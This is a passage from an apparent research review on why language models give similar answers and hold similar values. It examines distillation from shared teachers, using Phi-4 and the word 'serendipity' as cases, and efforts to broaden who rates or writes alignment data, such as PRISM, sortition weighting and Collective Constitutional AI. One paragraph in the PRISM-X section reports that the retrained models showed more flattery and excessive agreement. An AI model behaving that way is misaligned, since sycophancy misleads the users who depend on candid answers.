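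**Company policies.** Many developers have similar policies on harm, which could make their models' values more alike. Most answers could be unaffected, since no developer is likely to have a policy on a topic such as carrots. Haslett and colleagues suggest that training for harmlessness could explain why Chinese and American models both gave high ratings to statements about care. American participants also rated these statements highly, while Chinese participants gave them average ratings. Policies could also keep values different, because Chinese law imposes political requirements that American law does not. Haslett and colleagues couldn't test this because the survey had no Chinese answers to its questions about political systems. Their finding that Chinese models lean American applies mainly to personal morality.

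### Shared teachers and the problem of Phi-4

Many corpora contain the same earlier datasets or answers from the same few models, so distillation is an obvious possible cause of convergence. Parikh found a possible trace of it in the word "serendipity". The OLMo 3.1 base model never produced the word in 199 attempts, but after SFT it was the most common answer, at 14%. The SFT data includes examples, written by a language model, of a made-up tool that returns random words, most often "serendipity".

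This is a correlation in one model. The word appears in only 395 of 2.15 million examples, and later training reduced its share to 2%. Two smaller models that Parikh tested the same way, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3, did not produce the word at any stage.

Phi-4 is harder to reconcile with the distillation account. Microsoft trained it heavily on text written by OpenAI's GPT-4 models, yet it has the highest score of all 105 models, and 32% of its answers were unique to it. If learning from a popular teacher were enough to make a model conventional, Phi-4 should score close to GPT-4o, which scored 1.63. Two community-tuned models that also learned largely from synthetic data, Hermes 4 70B and WizardLM-2, scored 3.68 and 3.04.

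Random sampling explains much of this. When Parikh repeated the test at a temperature of 0, WizardLM-2 fell to 0.94, the lowest score of any model. Its most likely answers were the same as the other models', but at the usual temperature it often gave less likely ones. Hermes fell to about 1.8, and Phi-4 fell to 3.32 but still had the highest score.

The setting had no effect on 47 of the 105 models as their providers served them, including every Claude model, so some assistants may look conventional partly because of how companies run them. When Parikh turned off reasoning before an answer in 25 models that allowed it, their average score rose from 1.54 with their usual settings to 2.10.

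The rest of Phi-4's difference has several possible explanations. Much of its synthetic text teaches mathematics, science and coding, and such text seldom shows which flower, for example, the teacher model would name as a favourite. Some of the difference is also error. In a sample of 22 answers that only Phi-4 gave, 15 were valid, such as "pectolite" for a mineral, but most of the others were in the wrong category, such as "barometer" for a type of weather. The score also measures distance from all the other models together, so it could miss a specific resemblance to GPT-4. Parikh looked for unusually close pairs of models and found none, though 96 single words were too few for a sensitive test.

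Phi-4 is good evidence that heavy distillation doesn't by itself make a model's everyday answers conventional. It provides little evidence about values, because the census contains no contested questions. A student model that names rare minerals could still have learned to refuse the same requests as its teacher.

A comparison of two DeepSeek models suggests that the rest of the training recipe matters. V3-0324 and V3.2 descend from the same base model, and DeepSeek trained both with synthetic reasoning traces. V3-0324 scored 1.61, while V3.2 scored 3.23, the third highest in the census. At a temperature of 0 the scores were 1.48 and 2.03, so most of the gap comes from V3.2 sampling more widely. The difference is evidence that neither distillation nor pretraining is sufficient to cause convergence.

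### An experiment that would isolate distillation

Comparing released models can't settle the question, because they differ in too many ways. A better experiment would fine-tune each of several base models on answers from each of several teachers, keeping the prompts, the number and length of the answers, and the training settings the same. Training would stop after supervised fine-tuning, so that no judge or later policy could affect the result.

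Let $S_{\text{neither}}$ be the average agreement between two students with different bases and different teachers, $S_{\text{teacher}}$ the agreement when they share only a teacher, and $S_{\text{base}}$ the agreement when they share only a base. The two effects are

$$E_{\text{teacher}} = S_{\text{teacher}} - S_{\text{neither}}, \qquad E_{\text{base}} = S_{\text{base}} - S_{\text{neither}}$$

Suppose unrelated student models give the same answer 40% of the time, students with a common teacher 52% and students with a common base model 65%. Sharing a teacher then adds 12 percentage points and sharing a base adds 25. The 40% baseline would have to come from something all the students have in common, such as similar pretraining text, the prompts or the obviousness of some answers.

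The teachers would have to differ measurably from the start. If they all already give the same answer, such as the oak, two students who share a teacher can't end up any more alike than two who don't. Researchers could train the teachers to express different views, as Liu and colleagues did using answers from Democrats and Republicans. The base models should come from different developers and, if possible, have learned only from text written before ChatGPT appeared, so that no chatbot had already influenced them.

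Two more groups of students would help to interpret the result. One would learn from supervised human writers, with different writers for each base model. If these students agreed with one another as much as students of a single teacher did, distillation would not be the main cause. In the other group, each base model would learn from its own answers, which researchers would get by showing it a few examples of the format. They could then measure how much similarity comes from learning to answer questions, without any outside author. Human writers could produce about ten thousand answers, though paying them would probably cost more than the computing.

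The tests should include both one-word answers and stances on contested questions, since the teacher could affect one much more than the other. None of the test questions should appear in the training prompts. Every student should answer at the same temperature, and the researchers should repeat each training run several times to see how much the results vary by chance.

Parikh proposes a smaller experiment that a university team could run now. The team would train an open base model twice, with and without the synthetic examples that contain "serendipity", the favourite word in the census. If the word appeared only in the first model's answers, the examples would be its source. If it appeared in both models' answers, researchers would have to look for the source in the rest of the data or in the base model.

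## Can broader authorship make corpora and models less uniform?

Recruiting contributors from many countries, as Aya did, makes a model more varied only if those contributors disagree, the corpus keeps their disagreement, and training passes it on to the model. Several projects have tried to broaden authorship by asking people to rate answers or propose rules, but fewer have measured how the trained model changed.

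### PRISM

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) used Prolific to recruit 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Participants described their backgrounds and values, then held conversations with language models, some of them about controversial subjects. At the start of each conversation, they rated up to four answers from a pool of 21 models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave them no guidelines on what makes a good answer, and linked every rating to the participant's profile. The participants still all spoke English and were disproportionately white, Western and educated, and models wrote every answer they rated.

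The participants' preferences differed even when they asked roughly the same question, as when seven religious and seven non-religious people asked whether God exists. In the representative American sample, even the most popular model's answer had only a 45% chance of being a participant's first choice among the answers shown.

Training on these ratings changed a model, though it is unclear whether it changed the model's values. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of Llama 3.1 on everyone's pooled ratings and another that also learned each participant's preferences. Two years after the original study, 530 participants returned to compare the models without knowing which was which. On a 100-point scale, they rated the pooled model 4.3 points above the ordinary Llama model and the personalised one 5.8 points above it, so personalisation added only about 1.5 points.

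The new models wrote longer answers. An automated grader also found more flattery and excessive agreement, more attempts to act like a friend, and slightly less willingness to take a clear position. Much of the pooled model's advantage disappeared when the researchers controlled for length. They also had no comparison model trained on as many ratings from a narrow group, so the improvement could have come from extra human feedback, regardless of who gave it.

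Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, tested more directly whether the choice of raters matters. They used sortition, the lottery that organisers use to fill citizens' assemblies, to draw 145 PRISM raters who approximately matched American adults on seven traits, including religion and education. They trained one Llama model on this panel's preferences and another on those of all 1,394 available raters. GPT-5.2 then judged which model's answers better followed 75 principles that a representative group of Americans had helped to write, and chose the panel's model 61.8% of the time.

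The panel supplied only 5,737 comparisons, against 57,750 from the full group. Both models trained for the same number of steps, so the panel's model went through its data about 20 times and the other model only twice. The panel's model still ranked first after the researchers shortened its training, but a third model gives a better test. It learned from everyone, with weights that reflected the lottery:

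$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\pi_i L_i$$

$L_i$ is the average loss on rater $i$'s comparisons, $\pi_i$ is the chance that the lottery picks that rater, $n$ is the number of raters and $k$ is the panel size. The formula equals the average loss over all the panels the lottery could draw. The weighted model beat the unweighted one only 52.0% of the time. The formula also stops prolific raters from counting more than others, so this small gain may not come from better demographic balance.

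### When all the answers on offer are alike

Raters can't teach a model a value if none of the answers they choose from express it. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) asked 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to choose among answers that reflected different values. One scale ran from traditional and religious values to secular ones, and another from economic and physical security to self-expression. Preferences varied widely within each country. When 21 models answered the same prompts in English, nearly all their answers were secular and favoured self-expression. That range covered only 41% of people's preference scores.

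Suppose a grieving user wants an answer that draws on religious faith. If all four answers offered are secular, the user's choice among them can't show that preference. On average, only 15% of sets of four sampled answers included a traditional one. If each answer independently had the same chance of being traditional, that chance would be about 4%, and a rater would need to see 17 answers to have a 50% chance of finding one.

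Zhang and colleagues then tested whether training could teach a model such values. They used PRISM's prompts with three sets of candidate answers: independent samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and groups of four answers that one Llama model wrote together when instructed to represent diverse values. GPT-4o chose the answer closest to a particular value, such as tradition, and the researchers fine-tuned models on its choices.

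With the first two sets, the fine-tuned models beat their originals on the chosen value only about half the time, no better than chance. With the third set, they won about 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o both chose the training answers and judged the results, so these figures depend on how it classifies answers as traditional, but this was the same for all three sets. PRISM's answers probably differed enough in length and friendliness to teach those traits, but too little in values. Bhatia and colleagues gave a similar reason for the small effect of preference optimization on stances.

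Zhang and colleagues therefore used a model to write deliberately varied options for the Community Alignment dataset. The dataset contains 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, and 66% are in languages other than English. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same options, so developers can see where people disagree. However, the training experiments used PRISM's prompts and GPT-4o's choices. They show that models can learn a value when the options vary, but not that Community Alignment's contributors have made a model more varied.

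Asking a model for variety can also produce only superficial differences. *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) compared mathematics questions and essay feedback written by models with human examples. Prompting for diversity and further training mostly changed surface features without widening the range of teaching methods. A corpus builder who uses such prompts would need to check whether the answers differ in what they recommend as well as in their wording.

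### Varied questions and several teachers

Li and colleagues tried to make the prompts more diverse. Using their family tree of datasets, they took instructions only from datasets with no known parent, favouring those that had influenced many others. After removing near-duplicates, they had 570,000 instructions.

They measured diversity partly with the Vendi Score, whose standard form is

$$\text{Vendi} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Big)$$

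where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between instructions, divided by the number of instructions. The score is 1 if all the instructions are identical and equals their number if they have nothing in common, so it works as an effective number of different instructions. Their other measure, centroid distance, shows how far instructions lie from the centre of the set.

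| Dataset | Instructions | Vendi Score | Centroid distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lineage-aware dataset | 570,000 | 452.44 | 0.6385 |
| OpenHermes-2.5 | 615,000 | 437.76 | 0.6271 |
| Tülu 3 mixture | 939,000 | 375.78 | 0.6169 |
| OpenThoughts3 | 1.2 million | 133.26 | 0.4970 |

The new dataset's Vendi Score is 20% higher than that of the Tülu 3 mixture but only 3% higher than that of OpenHermes-2.5. These scores measure the questions, not the answers or a trained model. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the teacher model still limits the answers. If DeepSeek's R1 answered all 570,000 instructions, the corpus would cover more subjects but carry one teacher's values on all of them. It might also pass on more of those values, because a wider range of questions would elicit opinions that a narrower range would not.

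An obvious way to reduce uniformity is to use several teacher models. *Find Your Optimal Teacher* (2025) drew on 19 teacher models from five families and compared ways of choosing or mixing their answers. *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) describes mixing different teachers' reasoning in fixed proportions. Both evaluated skills such as mathematics, so neither shows whether mixing makes a student model's values more varied.

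Mixing answers from several teacher models can make a corpus less uniform only if the teachers disagree. If ten teachers each support a car ban in 90% of their answers, an equal mixture of their answers also supports it 90% of the time. If one of two teachers supports it 90% of the time and the other 10%, an equal mixture supports it half the time. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, answers from 21 models taught values less effectively than deliberately varied answers from one, so the number of teachers is a poor measure of the variety in a corpus.

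### Public input into principles

When developers train a model with written principles, the public can help to write them. In Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, 1,002 American adults proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's suggestions. Moderation left 275 statements, and software divided the voters into two groups by opinion. The researchers then scored each statement $s$ by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

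$$\text{GAC}(s) = \prod_{g} P(\text{agree} \mid g, s)$$

To be included, a statement needed a score of about 0.723, which it would reach if roughly 85% of each group agreed with it. If 95% of one group but only 50% of the other agreed that a chatbot should recommend public transport over driving, that statement would score 0.48 and the researchers would leave it out.

"Collective Constitutional AI" trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, and kept everything else the same, which makes it a stronger test of authorship than the comparisons of rater groups. About half the ideas in the two sets of principles overlapped. The model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on all nine dimensions tested, including disability, which the public's principles covered more fully.

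Broader authorship did not measurably change the model's political leaning, but it made the model's answers match those of every American political group 2 to 3 percentage points less well. Huang and colleagues suggest that the model declined to give opinions more often because the public had asked for impartiality.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that this process is a kind of majority rule, in which principles chosen by most participants govern the model for everyone. This is only partly true, because the scoring formula lets a minority block a rule if it is large enough to form one of the opinion groups, though a smaller minority has much less protection.

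Later projects collected public views but did not test their effect on a model in this way. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible answers to sensitive questions. A model that ranked the same answers according to the company's Model Spec agreed with the participants about 80% of the time. OpenAI adopted some proposed changes to the Spec and deferred or rejected others. It did not ask participants to approve the final proposals, and it did not report results from a retrained model.

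The Swiss project behind *Apertus* (2025) surveyed residents about eleven principles that its team had already drafted. In 71.8% of responses, people said a chatbot should always or definitely follow the principle. This agreement gives the principles some legitimacy, but people who approve of a broad principle may disagree about how a model should apply it to a question such as a car ban.

### Training on the whole range of answers

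Some researchers train models to reproduce how opinions are distributed. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on American survey results with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_x \sum_v P(v \mid x)\log Q(v \mid x)$$

where $P$ is the share of people who gave answer $v$ to question $x$, and $Q$ is the model's probability for that answer. As in ordinary SFT, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data, but most SFT corpora contain only one answer to each question.

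On questions held back from training, the average distance between the fine-tuned model's answers and the public's was 0.13, compared with 0.22 for the original model across the dataset. Using one temperature setting for all questions reduced the original model's distance to 0.17, so roughly half the improvement didn't require fine-tuning. Jo also found unpredictable side effects, such as a model losing some of its creative ability after training on answers from the game show *Family Feud*.

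*Spectrum Tuning* (2025) trains models to cover a range of answers and to adapt to examples in a prompt. On multiple-choice tasks from sources not used in training, the tuned models predicted answers better than their base models in 14 of 15 comparisons, and on free-text tasks they usually did about as well. Conventionally tuned versions of Gemma and Qwen gave less accurate probabilities than their base models in all ten comparisons. The method seems mainly to preserve variety that ordinary instruction tuning removes.

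Matching the distribution of people's opinions suits a model that simulates a survey better than one that gives advice. A chatbot that reproduced a 60–40 split on a car ban would support the ban with about six in ten users and oppose it with the rest, without telling any of them that people disagree. Explaining both positions might be more useful, even if every user received much the same answer.

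### Objections and replies

Recruiting by demographic group can hide disagreement within each group. Ten Brazilian raters can't represent the range of values that Zhang and colleagues found in Brazil, and Sana and colleagues concede that quotas are imperfect proxies for values. Still, leaving a group out can hurt its members. In simulations with PRISM's American data, Kirk and colleagues let 100 white participants choose a model for everyone. Compared with letting a representative 100 choose, this left the population as a whole at least as well off but non-white participants worse off. Developers could use demographic quotas to avoid leaving groups out and also recruit people with different opinions within each group.

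Making raters more representative may also change a model's behavior only on the trait they rate. When Ali and colleagues trained models on women's toxicity ratings, the models' emotional awareness did not change significantly.

A diverse group may also write alike if everyone follows the same rules, such as OpenAssistant's rule against taking sides. PRISM avoided this by letting participants decide what was good. Organisers who collect written demonstrations still need rules about accuracy and danger, but they could drop the ones about stance. Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues (2025), in *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way*, praise projects in which native speakers choose the questions as well as label the data, which gives contributors some control over what the corpus covers.

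Some uniformity is desirable. If one person in ten believes that the moon landing was faked, a model shouldn't say so in one answer out of ten, and most people would want every model to refuse to help with a massacre. *Living constitutions* (2026) proposes that the people who write a model's principles mark each one as settled, contested or underdetermined. Developers could then train for consistent answers on settled matters and preserve disagreement on contested ones. People would still argue about how to label each principle, and the evidence for the proposal comes from a simulation of the drafting process, not from a trained model.

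Cost is a harder objection to answer. Zhang and colleagues paid between $28 and $90 an hour for ratings. If writing a careful answer took 20 minutes, 10,000 answers at those rates would cost between about $93,000 and $300,000, while Alpaca's 52,000 records cost less than $500. Fortier and colleagues point out that the cost of annotation pushes organisations towards synthetic data, even though student models can inherit and amplify a teacher model's lack of diversity.

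A developer could save money by using synthetic text for mathematics and code and paying people to write only about contested questions. A small set of human-written answers could be enough, since Liu and colleagues found that a second round of supervised fine-tuning on a balanced corpus could undo a political preference. Fortier and colleagues' metaphor experiment suggests that an unusual answer would have to appear several times before a model learned it.

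Ratings cost less than written answers. PRISM paid its participants about £16,000 in total, at £9 an hour for an average of 70 minutes. Simulated participants would be cheaper, but they are poor substitutes for real people when studying disagreement. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate each participant. It reproduced the overall ranking of the four models almost perfectly, but when it held its own conversations, it picked the same favourite as the real person only 32% of the time, compared with 25% by chance.
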